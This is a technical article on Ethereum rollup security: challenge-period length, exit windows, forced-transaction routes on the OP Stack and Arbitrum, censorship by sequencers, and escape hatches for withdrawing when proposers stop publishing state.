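Most users avoid the wait by selling their claims to liquidity providers, who have to cover the cost of waiting. Buterin estimated that a shorter window could cut that cost by a factor of three to seven. A representative of Across, a bridge that pays users early, said that when $10 million more leaves a rollup than arrives, fees can reach 2 percent or more because few traders will lock up that much money for a week at any price. He guessed that a one-day wait would cap fees at around 0.25 percent, and a one-hour wait at around 0.02 percent. Greg Markou of Sprinter, which also does this kind of trade, expected a one-day wait to reduce fees by only 20 to 30 percent, because firms like his need their money back within hours.

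Buterin proposed a wait of one to two days at Stage 1 and seven at Stage 2. He reasoned that a Stage 1 rollup already fails if attackers compromise 75 percent of its council, and that a majority attack on Ethereum is about as extreme, so the Stage 1 wait need not withstand one. The worst disruption he could find without such an attack was a 2016 fault that split the network for 12 hours. A lone watcher who slept for eight hours just before a similar fault would lose 20 hours and could still object within a day. He conceded that one day was too short for a new challenger to check the software and risk a deposit of 3,600 ether, or for six of eight council members to respond to a bug, so he wanted to let any one council member extend the wait to seven days or more.

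The main objection, raised in replies to Buterin, was that a shorter wait would tempt dishonest validators to steal the billions of dollars held on rollups. He answered that the attackers would lose more in confiscated deposits than they could steal. Another participant replied that attackers could still profit by betting on a fall in the price of ether. Others feared that rollups would depend on their councils permanently, since moving to Stage 2 would mean going back to a seven-day wait. Supporters on the working group's call answered that the seven-day rule was already making users less safe, because many avoided it by using bridges whose operators they had to trust.

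L2BEAT's *Cont*, a follow-up from December 2025, estimated the cost of resisting a cheaper kind of attack, in which the attacker pays whoever builds each block to leave an objection out. The defender can offer a fee for including it, and in L2BEAT's pessimistic model the attacker has to match that fee in every block until the window closes. The defender therefore needs about

defender's fee = attacker's budget ÷ number of blocks in the window

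Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, or 7,200 a day. Against an attacker with $10 billion, the defender needs about $33 million for a one-hour window, $1.39 million for a day and $200,000 for a week. These figures assume that one objection is enough because it automatically extends the window to seven days. The cost would be much higher if the defender had to get many transactions included, or if the attacker published a thousand false roots at once. The defender does not get these fees back.

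Ed Felten of Offchain Labs, the company behind Arbitrum, told the working group that the model covered only one of the tactics an attacker could use, according to notes from its December 2025 call. He said an attacker could also, for example, flood a challenger's computer with traffic or disrupt the network that passes transactions to block builders, and could combine these tactics with bribery. He doubted that anyone could currently guarantee that a transaction would get onto Ethereum within 24 hours, whatever the challenger paid.

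In April 2026, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* set a minimum of five days for Stage 1 and left Stage 2 at seven. One of the five days was for a bidding contest, which a defender could win against a $100 billion attacker with a fee of about $14 million. The other four were for network failures and were eight times Buterin's worst case. That margin partly answers Felten, but L2BEAT chose it by judgement rather than from the analysis he had asked for. The rule also resolved the case of Arbitrum One, whose challenge period had been 6 days and 8 hours because its developers had assumed slower blocks. L2BEAT had left it at Stage 1 while the discussion continued.

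A shorter challenge period gives a user facing a hostile upgrade more time to decide whether to leave. In the ten-day example, cutting it from seven days to five doubles her time to decide from two days to four. But it also gives honest challengers less time to stop a false root, so she could lose everything she has in the bridge even if she never tries to leave.

### Many instant upgrades, few recorded disasters

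The best count of missing exit windows is still the July 2025 sample of Ishmaev and colleagues, who took their data on 129 projects from L2BEAT's risk ratings:

| Weakness | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regular upgrades can take effect at once | 111 | 86.0% |
| Withdrawals freeze if the approved proposers fail | 65 | 50.4% |
| Proofs depend on data that is not on chain | 35 | 27.1% |
| The system accepts false state roots | 32 | 24.8% |
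| No way in if the sequencer fails or refuses | 17 | 13.2% |

A project can have several of these weaknesses. At least 47 projects had both instant upgrades and withdrawals that depended on approved proposers, since 111 and 65 add up to 47 more than the total. The 18 projects outside the top row may still expose users to sudden changes, because that category covers only regular upgrades, not emergency ones.

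Ishmaev and colleagues compare these weaknesses with their list of 32 incidents, collected from L2BEAT's project pages and the projects' public statements. Besides the 19 sequencer disruptions and six bridge or withdrawal problems, there were four exploits or security flaws and three cases of censorship or failed forced inclusion. The most common weakness, instant upgrades, hardly appears in the list.

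One reason is that the study sorts incidents into four categories, none of which is for upgrades. It lists Blast's 2024 upgrade, exactly the kind of change that an exit window is meant to delay, as censorship, and an emergency upgrade at Scroll in May 2025 as a security issue. The totals can therefore include instant upgrades without identifying them.

Even a complete list with no hostile upgrades would be weak evidence that they are rare. If all 111 projects had run for a year without one, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 111, or about 2.7 percent a year, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. At that rate, a user who kept money in one project for ten years would have about a one-in-four chance of going through a hostile upgrade. The uncertainty is even greater because many projects share code or operators, so they are not independent observations.

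Ishmaev and colleagues give missing exit windows a high priority, however few incidents there have been, because a single hostile upgrade could do so much damage.

The figures can also understate a problem, because L2BEAT's category records only whether a forced route exists, not whether anyone can use it. Only 13.2 percent of projects had no way around a failed sequencer, yet sequencer failures dominate the incidents. In many cases a forced route existed, but its settings or technical requirements made it impractical for ordinary users. The study also cannot show whether longer delays would have reduced losses, because its two datasets do not match case by case and it makes no causal claims.

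Ishmaev and colleagues argue that users benefit from lower fees but have no say in upgrades, while the people who control upgrades collect fees or hold tokens and are mostly insulated from users' losses. Large investors may also have preferential access that lets them leave early. Ishmaev and colleagues recommend at least 30 days' notice for any non-emergency change that affects withdrawals, proofs or data availability.

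### Letting objectors leave, or making them heard

A fixed delay is the same length however many users object. Some systems instead tie the delay to the users who want to leave.

MolochDAO, a fund that Ethereum developers set up in 2019 to pay for shared software, lets members withdraw their money after losing a vote. Members hold shares in a common pool. After they approve a grant, there is a fixed grace period during which anyone who did not vote for it can "ragequit" by exchanging their shares for a proportional part of the pool. Those who voted for the grant must stay until it goes through. If more than about two-thirds of the shares leave, the grant fails, so the remaining members do not have to pay for all of it. Leaving takes a single transaction, so almost all of the grace period is exit window.

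Lido, a service that stakes its users' ether with Ethereum validators, cannot promise a quick exit. Depositors receive a token called stETH, and turning it back into ether can take days or weeks if many people are leaving. Holders of a separate token, LDO, vote on changes to Lido. In 2025 Lido introduced Dual Governance, which lets stETH holders delay those changes by locking their tokens in a protest contract.

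Under the settings Lido launched with, the delay starts to grow once protesters have locked 1 percent of all stETH. It rises in a straight line from 5 days at that point to 45 days at 10 percent. If s is the percentage locked, between 1 and 10, then

delay in days = 5 + 40 × (s − 1) ÷ 9

so protesters with 4 percent could hold up a change for about 18 days. If they still have more than 10 percent locked after 45 days, Lido enters a state that is also called a rage quit, and LDO holders cannot carry out any changes until the protesters' tokens have gone through withdrawal. The delay then depends on how long it actually takes people to leave, which no one could have known when choosing a fixed number.

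This protects depositors who have no vote, but only if enough of them act together. One percent of stETH is far more than a typical holder owns, so small depositors rely on large ones to object. Large holders could also delay a change that most depositors want. Buterin's proposal to let one council member extend a challenge period would make an extension much easier to trigger, but ordinary users could not trigger it themselves.

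### An upgrade that waits for the queue to empty

Even a long delay does not help a user whose withdrawal is still waiting when the delay ends. Chaliasos and colleagues show this with a formal model of a zero-knowledge rollup. They wrote the model in Alloy, a language for describing software designs, whose analyser searches for sequences of events that break a stated property. They assumed that the operators and administrators might both be malicious.

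In the model, a user who cannot rely on the sequencer puts her transaction in a queue on Layer 1. Every new state has to include the transaction at the head of that queue, so the rollup cannot progress while ignoring it. The analyser found a problem with upgrades that depend only on a timer. A user adds a transaction to the empty queue. The administrators announce an upgrade that bans that transaction and apply it when the timer runs out. The rollup now has to process a transaction it is not allowed to process, so it freezes.

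The same weakness can trap users without a ban. An attacker could fill the queue with other transactions after the announcement, so that a user who asked to leave in good time would still be waiting when the upgrade took effect. Both cases can occur even with a long delay. A 30-day timer would be vulnerable if the queue took 31 days to clear.

Their solution replaces the simple timer with four steps:

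1. The administrators publish the upgrade on Layer 1.
2. For a fixed period, users can still add transactions to the queue, including withdrawals.
3. When the period ends, the queue closes to new entries, and the rollup can finalise new states only by working through it.
4. The upgrade takes effect once the queue is empty.

The model then guarantees that every transaction in the queue by the end of the period becomes final before the upgrade, so the administrator cannot upgrade without first letting objectors' transactions through. The administrator could still use an upgrade to ban an address, as Blast's did, but whoever controls the address, including a thief, would have time to withdraw first.

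The guarantee is limited because Alloy checks every possible case only up to a certain size. The result therefore relies on the common assumption that design errors show up in small examples. Checking the upgrade model with up to five objects of each kind took more than six minutes, and the time grew exponentially with size. Chaliasos and colleagues also could not model every possible upgrade, so they used a change to the list of banned transactions to represent all upgrades.

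The model also treats a transaction as complete once it is part of the final state, but a user who is withdrawing still has to collect her money from the bridge on Layer 1, and the upgrade may have replaced the bridge before she does. To protect her fully, the new bridge would have to honour old claims, or the upgrade would have to wait until she had time to collect. Nothing in the design forces the operator to process the queue, and if the operator stops, neither the upgrade nor the withdrawal takes effect.

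## Forced inclusion: getting a transaction through when the sequencer stops or refuses

An exit window doesn't help a user if the sequencer never accepts their withdrawal request. Base's operator runs five copies of its sequencer so that another can take over if one breaks. According to L2BEAT's *Sequencing* page, this makes outages less likely but doesn't protect users the operator refuses to serve, because the same company controls all five.

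Forced inclusion lets a user bypass the sequencer by sending a transaction to a contract on Ethereum, the rollup's Layer 1. The rollup's rules then require the rollup to process the transaction within a fixed time. This has to work both when the sequencer is down for everyone and when it is running normally but ignoring one user.

### The OP Stack: one transaction, up to 12 hours

The OP Stack is the software behind OP Mainnet and many other rollups, and Base uses the same forced route. Optimism's *Forced Transaction* describes the steps:

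1. The user calls a contract on Ethereum named OptimismPortal, which also handles ordinary deposits. She specifies the transaction she wants to make on the rollup, such as a withdrawal. She does not have to deposit any money.
2. The portal records her request in an event on Ethereum.
3. Every rollup node reads Ethereum's blocks and turns the event into a rollup transaction. A running sequencer has to include it within 30 minutes.
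4. If the sequencer is down, it has 12 hours to come back and include the transaction itself. Optimism calls this the sequencing window.
5. When the window expires, the nodes build the missing blocks themselves, by a rule they all share. These blocks contain only forced transactions, and ordinary ones wait until the sequencer has returned and caught up.

The user submits her request once, and nobody has to submit anything further. In the finished chain, her transaction has a timestamp close to that of the Ethereum block containing her request, even if the nodes process it many hours later.

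The cost depends on how busy Ethereum is. *Unstoppable Sequencing*, a proposal from the developers of a rollup called Facet, estimates that a forced transaction uses at least 100,000 units of gas, the measure of computation that Ethereum users pay for. It assumes a crisis price of 100 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ether) and an ether price of $4,000, so the forced transaction costs at least $40. Completing the withdrawal on Layer 1 uses at least 200,000 more units, or $80. At those prices, the user in the earlier example would pay at least $120 to withdraw her $100. At 1 gwei, she would pay about $1.20.

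### Arbitrum: two transactions, up to 24 hours

Arbitrum One, another large optimistic rollup, requires a second step. Arbitrum's *Forced transactions* sets out the procedure:

1. The user signs a normal rollup transaction and sends it to the delayed inbox, a contract on Ethereum, which records the message and the block in which it arrived.
2. A running sequencer picks up the message, by default once Ethereum marks that block as safe. It has to take messages in the order they arrived, so it cannot skip hers and process the next one.
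3. If the sequencer has not included the message after 7,200 Ethereum blocks, about 24 hours, anyone can call a function named forceInclusion. The call puts her message, and every earlier one still waiting, into the rollup's official order.
4. Every node reads the new order and processes the messages.

Since one call covers all the earlier messages, a single volunteer can force the whole queue through. Nodes are then guaranteed to process each message, but the transaction in it can still fail. A signed transaction has a fixed fee limit, and if fees on the rollup rise above it during the 24-hour wait, nodes drop the transaction and the user never gets a receipt. Arbitrum's sample code therefore sets the limit at three times the current rate. Nodes also drop the transaction if the user has since sent another from the same account, or no longer has enough money on the rollup to cover it.

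After a forced withdrawal executes, the user can collect her ether on Ethereum once a 6.4-day challenge period ends. If the sequencer ignores her for the full 24 hours, the whole exit takes at least 7.4 days, assuming somebody publishes a state root that covers the withdrawal.

| | OP Stack | Arbitrum One |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sends | One request to the portal on Layer 1 | One message to the delayed inbox on Layer 1 |
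| Who acts next | Nobody; the nodes include it automatically | Anyone, by calling forceInclusion |
| Longest wait | 12 hours | 24 hours, and less after long delays |
| Cost | One Layer 1 transaction, which also covers the rollup's fee | Two Layer 1 transactions, plus the rollup's fee |
| Who can close the route | Whoever can upgrade the portal | The chain's owner, by pausing the inbox or limiting it to approved accounts |

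If Arbitrum's owner pauses the inbox, nobody can add new messages, but anyone can still force through the messages already there. A user who expects trouble is therefore better off sending her message early.

On both systems, forcing a transaction takes more care if the user's money sits in a contract, such as a multisignature wallet. When a contract on Ethereum sends a forced request, the rollup treats it as coming from a different address, so the request does not count as coming from the owner of the matching wallet on the rollup. Ordinary accounts with a single private key do not have this problem.

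### Why the sequencer gets hours of grace

A shorter wait would help censored users, but it could undo other users' confirmed transactions. A sequencer confirms transactions within about a second, well before it posts them to Ethereum. If it then fails, some confirmed transactions exist only in the copies it has sent to nodes. If a forced transaction enters Ethereum's record before those blocks are posted, the nodes have to discard them. On Arbitrum, a working sequencer tries to restore up to 1,024 of the discarded messages, but some may fail because the balances they depended on have changed. If the sequencer is still down, nobody restores them. Optimism describes its 12-hour wait as a compromise between giving the operator time to recover and leaving users uncertain about what has happened.

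*Proposal*, a post on Arbitrum's governance forum, argued for cutting the forced-inclusion delay from 24 hours to 4. Ethereum needs at least 12.8 minutes to make a block final, so the sequencer needs some delay to include messages safely, but far less than a day. The post's main concern was applications that rely on users being able to object to false claims, because their developers have to allow for the sequencer blocking every objection for 24 hours. Arbitrum's current guide still gives 24 hours as the normal maximum.

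That guide covers only Arbitrum One and its sister chain Nova. Arbitrum's general documentation gives a default of about 5,760 blocks, or about 19 hours, for chains built with its software, so a user of another chain has to look up that chain's setting.

### What changed with BoLD

BoLD is the dispute system that opened Arbitrum's validation to anyone. It also introduced a delay buffer, which shortens the forced-inclusion wait if the sequencer keeps holding messages back.

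The buffer solved a problem for rollups that settle on Arbitrum One instead of directly on Ethereum. A dispute on such a chain consists of moves that both sides submit to Arbitrum One, and Arbitrum One's sequencer could hold up each of them for 24 hours. *AIP*, the governance proposal for BoLD, multiplies the two:

added delay = 24 hours × number of moves

According to L2BEAT's technical walkthrough *Sequencing*, a dispute has around 60 moves and could take 60 days. With a seven-day challenge period, honest challengers would run out of time.

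The buffer starts at 14,400 Ethereum blocks, or 48 hours. If the sequencer delays a message by more than 30 minutes, the contract subtracts the excess from the buffer. Anyone can force a message through after 24 hours or the time left in the buffer, whichever is shorter, but never sooner than 30 minutes. The buffer refills by about one day for every 20 days without long delays.

A sequencer that used up its allowance on the first few moves of a dispute could delay each later move by only half an hour. Sixty moves would take roughly three to four days instead of 60 days. BoLD changes less for one person trying to withdraw, because the first forced message in an outage still waits the full 24 hours if the allowance is at least that large.

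For a user trying to withdraw from Arbitrum One, BoLD's more important change is that anyone who can afford the deposit can now publish the state root her withdrawal needs.

### Queues that a sequencer can stall

Not every queue on Layer 1 gives users a guarantee. L2BEAT sorts rollups into three categories according to what users can do when the sequencer fails:

| L2BEAT's category | What users can do | Example |
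|---|---|---|
| Self sequence (green) | Produce blocks themselves, or force a transaction in after a limited wait | Arbitrum One, OP Mainnet, Base |
| Enqueue via L1 (yellow) | Add a transaction to a queue that the sequencer can stop processing | ZKsync, a zero-knowledge rollup |
| No mechanism (red) | Nothing, without the operator's help | Starknet in August 2023 |

A rollup that runs a single application can also qualify for the green category by freezing if it misses the deadline, so that users can withdraw from its last state.

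L2BEAT explains that in the yellow category, the sequencer cannot skip individual transactions in the queue, but it can stop processing the queue altogether. It therefore cannot refuse one person without refusing everyone behind her. This makes quiet discrimination harder, but the sequencer still has no deadline for processing the queue. *Understanding L2Beat (1)*, by nic619, gives ZKsync as the example and notes that its sequencer can ignore the queue indefinitely. Some queues protect users even less. On one rollup that L2BEAT reviewed, the operator could install a filter without notice and use it to block withdrawal requests.

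Taiko, a rollup whose blocks Ethereum's own validators can propose, does process its queue, but slowly. According to L2BEAT's *Stages edge cases*, in the worst case Taiko takes one forced transaction from the queue every 255 batches. The longest wait for a transaction at position n in the queue is then about

255 × n × time between batches

If a batch arrived every 12 seconds, the first person in the queue would wait up to 51 minutes, and the hundredth up to 85 hours. An attacker could fill the queue to make everyone who came later wait longer. Arbitrum avoids this because one call includes the whole queue. The OP Stack limits the gas forced transactions can use in each Ethereum block, so users compete for space on Ethereum instead of waiting their turn on the rollup.

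On Starknet, a user can record a message on Ethereum and then ask members of the Security Council to include it. A minority of the council can do this without the sequencer, but L2BEAT notes that they don't have to, and that no deadline applies if they agree. If nobody processes the message, the user can cancel it after about five days. This is an improvement on August 2023, when *SoK* (Motepalli, Freitas and Livshits, 2023) listed Starknet and Polygon zkEVM as having no forced-inclusion route, and zkSync Era as having one that the operator could refuse.

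In Ishmaev and colleagues' sample, 17 of the 129 projects had no mechanism. The other 112 include some with queues that the sequencer can stall, so at most 112 offered a route with a deadline. Of the four rollups with centralised sequencers on L2BEAT's comparison page in October 2026, Arbitrum One, Base and OP Mainnet let users force a transaction in, and Starknet does not. These four are among the largest rollups, and smaller ones may do worse.

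Delays vary widely even within the green category. L2BEAT rated a project "Self sequence" with a delay of up to seven days, 14 times the OP Stack's. To a censored user, the delay is the same as a temporary pause, and L2BEAT has asked whether it should cap such delays at about seven days. If a rollup's upgrades depend entirely on a Security Council, it has no exit window to subtract the delay from, so the delay does not affect its rating.

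### Base's halts and Soneium's blocked token

On 25 June 2026, Base stopped producing blocks. Its status log, copied in IsDown's *Base Mainnet Chain Stall* (2026), shows the first alert at 16:03 UTC and new blocks at 17:51. The sequencer had produced an invalid block, and no block could follow it. The stall also disrupted deposits and withdrawals, according to The Block's *Coinbase-incubated Base suffers mainnet chain stall interrupting block production* (2026). The next day Base halted again with similar symptoms. The log shows new blocks 14 minutes after the alert, while The Block's *Base suffers second mainnet stall in two days* (2026) put the recovery at 38 minutes.

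Forced inclusion would not have let anyone exit during either halt. The first lasted nearly two hours, well short of the 12-hour window, so a user who sent a forced transaction at the start would still have waited for the sequencer to return. Her transaction might have been among the first processed, however, because after an outage of more than 30 minutes an OP Stack sequencer first produces blocks that contain only transactions from Layer 1, until it has caught up.

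The halts also affected other Base nodes, which their operators had to restart before the nodes could follow the chain again. Forced inclusion does not address this kind of failure, because the OP Stack's guarantee relies on independent nodes reading Ethereum and building the next block correctly. If a fault stops those nodes as well as the sequencer, a forced transaction stays on Ethereum until someone repairs the software.

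In a short outage, borrowers can get better protection from the applications they use. When Base halted in August 2025, Chainlink, a service that supplies prices to contracts, stopped updating its prices. Blockworks' *Base outage highlights growing pains of a chain with real users* reported that this froze several lending platforms and kept them from selling borrowers' collateral at the wrong price.

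In January 2025, Soneium, a rollup from a Sony subsidiary, blocked trading in a token called AIBO that may have infringed a trademark, according to Lehman's *Beyond Stage 2*. Soneium blocked the trades at the sequencer, so a holder could have used forced inclusion to move or sell the token. This would have worked much better for a holder who wanted to keep control of her tokens than for one who wanted to trade, because a trader would have had to choose her terms in advance, and a speculative token's price could change a great deal in 12 hours.

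Soneium could also have closed the route with an upgrade, as Blast did. Lehman writes that an administrator could also replace the contract that accepts blocks, or change a setting without changing the code, such as reducing the gas limit for forced transactions to zero. He proposes keeping the forced route out of any upgradeable contract. He co-founded Facet, which promotes itself on this property, but the Blast case supports his point that the reliability of a forced route depends on the limits placed on whoever can change it.

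### Who has used it, and the tools that help

There is little public evidence that people use forced inclusion to escape a failed sequencer, partly because sequencers usually come back before the wait ends, as Base's did. Forced transactions on the OP Stack are also hard to count, since they go through the same contract as ordinary deposits and look the same on Ethereum. On Arbitrum, anyone could count calls to the separate forceInclusion function, but the count would miss every message that the sequencer picked up in time. A low count would not show that ordinary users had no need for forced inclusion, since it is often impractical for them.

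LimeChain, a blockchain development company, released a tool called Exit Hatch in February 2026 that lets people use the route without code. *Finding the Hardline* (Todorov, 2026) explains that a user would otherwise have to read a contract's code and call the contract by hand through a block explorer, a website that displays what is on a blockchain. Exit Hatch has a button for each step of a withdrawal and a countdown for the challenge period. It supports seven networks, including OP Mainnet, Base, Arbitrum and Soneium.

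Todorov's account of the first step leaves it unclear how well Exit Hatch would work in an outage. He describes a call to a contract on the rollup that confirms in about two minutes and costs an ordinary rollup fee, which is how a withdrawal works when the sequencer is running. With the sequencer down, the user would need to send the request to the portal on Ethereum, pay Ethereum's fee and wait up to 12 hours. Before relying on Exit Hatch, she should check that its first step asks her to sign a transaction on Ethereum.

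Arbitrum's software library for developers has a similar problem. It can search for a waiting message and force it in automatically, but the search ignores the delay buffer and covers only about three days, so it can report that no message is ready when the contract would already accept one.

A user also needs ether on Ethereum to pay for the forced transaction. Many people never acquire any because their wallets hide this requirement. Blockworks notes that Base's own app lets people open a wallet with an email address and pays or hides their fees. These users are the least likely to have ether on Ethereum when the rollup stops.

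### A loan that lasts seconds

The usual argument for forced inclusion assumes that the user wants to withdraw and can wait, but the borrower in the Starknet forum post cannot wait. If the price of her collateral falls, she can save it by immediately repaying part of the loan. A forced repayment arrives 12 or 24 hours later, after a trader has bought the collateral at a discount.

The borrower is most at risk when the sequencer keeps running but holds back only her transactions. In a full outage, the traders who would buy her collateral cannot transact either, and a frozen price feed may protect her when the chain restarts. If the sequencer excludes only her, it could still process their transactions, and cutting Arbitrum's forced-inclusion delay to 4 hours, or even to 30 minutes, would not protect her from liquidation.

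The post proposed decentralised sequencing, in which several independent operators take turns to produce blocks, so that a transaction refused by one can go into the next operator's block. Suppose a fraction f of the operators refuse the transaction, and the system picks the operator for each block at random. The chance that all of the next n blocks exclude it is fⁿ. To have a 99 percent chance of getting in, a user has to wait

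n = ln(0.01) ÷ ln(f) blocks, rounded up

If half the operators refuse her, she would wait seven blocks, or less than a minute and a half on a chain with a block every 12 seconds.

The result depends on how the operators take turns. Polygon PoS, an Ethereum-linked chain with 104 validators, has one validator produce 6,400 blocks in a row. At two seconds a block, that validator can ignore a user for more than three and a half hours. Aztec, a privacy-focused rollup with more than 3,000 sequencers, picks a new producer for each slot, but more than two-thirds of a committee must approve each block. If a third of the committee refuses every block that contains a user's transaction, it cannot get in by that route. *Understanding Sequencer Decentralization*, a framework for judging these designs that the research company Nethermind developed with L2BEAT, warns that small committees can concentrate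 power even when anyone can join the wider group.

Starknet had not yet solved the problem by October 2026. Five proposers took turns, but StarkWare, the company behind Starknet, controlled all of them, so L2BEAT gave them no credit for resisting censorship. L2BEAT also found that none of the live systems it compared had both independent sequencers and a way to force transactions through Ethereum by a deadline. The borrower needs independent sequencers for the next few seconds, and a user who is leaving needs the deadline in case every sequencer refuses her transaction. The Starknet post recommended both for Stage 2.

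### Letting anyone post batches

*Unstoppable Sequencing* addresses a different weakness of forced inclusion, which can get a few people out but cannot keep the rollup running. Each forced transaction needs its own transaction on Ethereum, an expense that a sequencer avoids by packing many transactions into a batch. The proposal cites a single Ethereum transaction in which Base posted 384 kilobytes of transactions. That is enough for roughly 3,800 transfers of about 100 bytes each, or 380 exchange trades of about a kilobyte each. Base paid about as much as forcing one transaction would have cost, since the blobs that held the data were almost free at the time.

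The proposal would let anyone post a batch:

1. A volunteer, or a company that needs its own transactions processed, collects signed transactions from users.
2. It adds a short header that identifies the rollup and posts the batch to Ethereum. To save money, it can share a blob with other rollups.
3. Rollup nodes scan every Ethereum transaction for batches with that header.
4. The nodes place the official sequencer's batches first, then everyone else's, then any transactions that users forced in individually.
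5. They run the transactions in that order and skip any that are invalid.

A rollup can still reserve part of each block for an official sequencer that offers instant confirmations. If that sequencer fails, other people's batches fill the space, and the rollup carries on at close to its normal capacity.

For the borrower, this could reduce the wait from hours to the time it takes someone to get a batch onto Ethereum. The official sequencer would still have an advantage because its batches go first. If it wanted her collateral, it could place a trader's purchase ahead of her repayment in the same block.

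The design also needs a way to pay the people who post batches. Whoever builds the next Ethereum block can copy a volunteer's batch and collect the fees, so volunteers would need a side agreement with users or some other reason to take part. If a block is full, transactions at the end drop out and someone has to pay to post them again. An attacker could also fill blobs with worthless transactions. The proposal assumes six blobs per block, so nodes would have to check and discard about 7,500 worthless transactions every 12 seconds, a load it describes as manageable.

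A reader on the forum where the proposal appeared objected that scanning all of Ethereum's data would make nodes expensive to run. The reply was that even at 64 blobs per block, nodes would read about 0.7 megabytes a second, a small load next to executing transactions and storing balances. That answers the objection, but the proposal's main claim, that the rollup would keep near-normal capacity after its sequencer failed, is still an estimate. Keeping that capacity would depend on enough people being ready to collect and post batches at short notice.

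### Ethereum has to include the first transaction

Every route here starts with a transaction on Ethereum, and L2BEAT assumes in its stated delays that Ethereum includes it. The waiting period for a forced transaction begins only after that. If Ethereum's block producers refuse to include the request for three days, a 12-hour wait becomes three and a half days. On Arbitrum, the user depends on Ethereum again when she or someone else calls forceInclusion.

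Ethereum has no forced-inclusion rule of its own. FOCIL, a proposal for validators to list transactions that the next block must include, was not live in October 2026. Ethereum relies on having many validators who take turns proposing blocks. Most get their blocks from specialist builders, who can leave a transaction out. L2BEAT's *Stages edge cases* attributes most of Ethereum's current censorship resistance to the minority of validators who build their own blocks.

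A small minority of honest block producers is usually enough to get a transaction included. By the formula above, if 90 percent of block producers refuse a transaction, the user still has a 99 percent chance of getting it in within 44 blocks, or about nine minutes, which is a minor delay compared with a 12-hour wait. A majority of validators can keep the request out by also rejecting any block that contains it, so that the honest minority's blocks no longer count. A rollup's contracts cannot overcome this, and the remedy is the same fork that the seven-day challenge period is meant to allow time for.

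Some rollups also limit which validators can help a user get a transaction through. Taiko can add a contract that allows only approved validators with a deposit to produce its blocks. L2BEAT expects independent validators who build their own blocks to be the least likely to sign up. FOCIL could get a user's request onto Ethereum but could not make Taiko's contract accept it, so such a rollup would need a separate way to force transactions through.

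Users of a chain that settles on another rollup send forced transactions to that rollup instead of to Ethereum, so the rollup's sequencer can delay them. If that sequencer stops producing blocks, the countdown to forced inclusion stops too, because the contract that measures the wait depends on new blocks.

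## Escape hatches: withdrawing when no new state is published

At the end of May 2026, Base stopped publishing state roots on Ethereum for about a day and a half. Base blamed a fault in a TEE enclave, the sealed area of a processor that attests to new roots, according to its status log as copied in IsDown's *Base Mainnet Withdrawal Delay* (2026). It posted the incident notice at 15:55 UTC on 29 May, closed it at 03:38 UTC on 31 May, and listed withdrawals as the only service affected. The upgrade that introduced this proof system went live the day before the notice, according to Bankless' *Base Deploys Its Azul Upgrade on Mainnet* (2026).

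Forced inclusion could not have sped up anyone's exit during the halt. It puts a withdrawal into the rollup's chain, but the bridge releases funds only if a published state root covers that withdrawal, and Base had stopped publishing state roots.

A developer who posts as donnoh.eth said in a comment republished by the crypto exchange MEXC that state updates had been down for over 30 hours and nobody had noticed because withdrawals took seven days anyway. But Base says the proof system introduced the day before the notice allows withdrawals in as little as one day when its two kinds of proof agree. A halt of a day and a half would more than double that wait. Proposals halted again on 9 October. According to Pingoru's *Base Outage History*, which copies the same log, 33 minutes after its first notice Base announced that they had resumed.

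In both cases the proposer came back. Users whose proposer never returns need a different way out.

### Someone else publishes, or each user leaves alone

One remedy lets other people take over when the proposer has published no new state for a set period, commonly five to seven days. L2BEAT calls this "Self propose". The replacement reads the transaction data on Ethereum, computes the resulting state and publishes a root, backed by a validity proof or a deposit, depending on the type of rollup. The rollup then continues with every transaction intact, and users withdraw as usual. Base allows something similar at any time, since it says anyone can post validity proofs. Its status notices in May reported only the fault and the repair, so it is unclear from them whether an outsider tried to publish the missing state.

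Figueira and colleagues point out that this remedy works against a proposer who has vanished but may fail against a malicious one, who could publish a root shortly before each deadline to keep the role closed. Opening the role also lets strangers submit proofs to a system that only a few trusted parties have used until then, and several of them may waste effort computing the same root.

The other remedy lets each user prove her balance against the last root that the Layer 1 contract accepted. The bridge then pays her directly, without a proposer.

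This matters most when the proof system has failed, because a new proposer would be stuck too. In May 2025, a bug in ZKsync's sequencer software produced an unprovable batch of transactions on a chain called Abstract. According to ZKsync's *Incident Report*, withdrawals waited for an emergency upgrade, and the Security Council checked the batch by hand. In August 2025, Scroll's prover failed on some transactions. A newer version could prove them, but the Layer 1 contract did not yet accept its proofs. Outsiders could not make the necessary upgrade, which the team submitted 14 hours after the first alert.

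Most rollups used to offer neither remedy. In December 2024, Figueira and colleagues took these shares from L2BEAT's ratings:

| If the proposer fails | Share of rollups |
|---|---|
| Users withdraw directly with a proof | 10.4% |
| Anyone can propose after a silence | 20.8% |
| Only approved proposers can act | 68.8% |

The percentages are consistent with 5, 10 and 33 of 48 rollups. L2BEAT labels the last group "Cannot withdraw". That group's share was about half in the latest tally, the July 2025 sample of Ishmaev and colleagues. The lower share doesn't prove that rollups improved, because the 2025 sample is much larger and includes other kinds of system. Individual ratings do change. Scroll was in the bottom row in December 2024 and has since moved to the middle one.

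### From the last proven root to the payout

Figueira and colleagues, who work at the rollup company Zircuit, published a direct-withdrawal design for the OP Stack in March 2025. They explain it for a zero-knowledge rollup, where every root on Ethereum comes with a proof:

1. A Layer 1 contract records the time at which it accepts each root. If a fixed time T passes without a new one, the hatch opens. Nobody has to vote or sign anything.
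2. The user asks a rollup node for a Merkle proof of her account under the last accepted root. Any node with a full copy of that state can produce it.
3. She sends the proof to the bridge on Ethereum. The bridge looks up the last root and its timestamp, checks that T has passed and checks her proof against the root.
4. The bridge pays out her entire ether balance.
5. The bridge stores a nullifier, a marker showing that this account has already taken this asset, and rejects any second claim.

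A user normally withdraws by proving that she requested the withdrawal on the rollup. With an escape hatch, she instead proves that she had the money, so she doesn't need to send a transaction on the rollup. She can only withdraw her full balance, because the design records each escape with a yes-or-no marker, which can't show how much is left.

The hatch ignores everything after the last proven root, including transactions already on Ethereum, because no one has verified that data. A failing sequencer could have added transactions that create money for itself.

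Some honest transactions disappear as a result. Suppose a user had $100 at the last root and then received $40 from a friend. She can escape with $100, and the $40 goes back to the friend. If she had instead paid a shop $30, she could still escape with $100 and the shop would get nothing. IPTF, an Ethereum group that publishes guidance on privacy for institutions, estimates the interval between roots at minutes to hours. Users whose deposits reached the bridge after the last root are worse off, because the bridge has their ether but the root doesn't record who owns it. Figueira and colleagues do not describe a way to refund these deposits.

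The rollback also protects the user most at risk in the ordinary procedure, whose balance the rollup had destroyed before any root recorded her claim. The last proven root still includes her balance, so she can withdraw it through the escape hatch.

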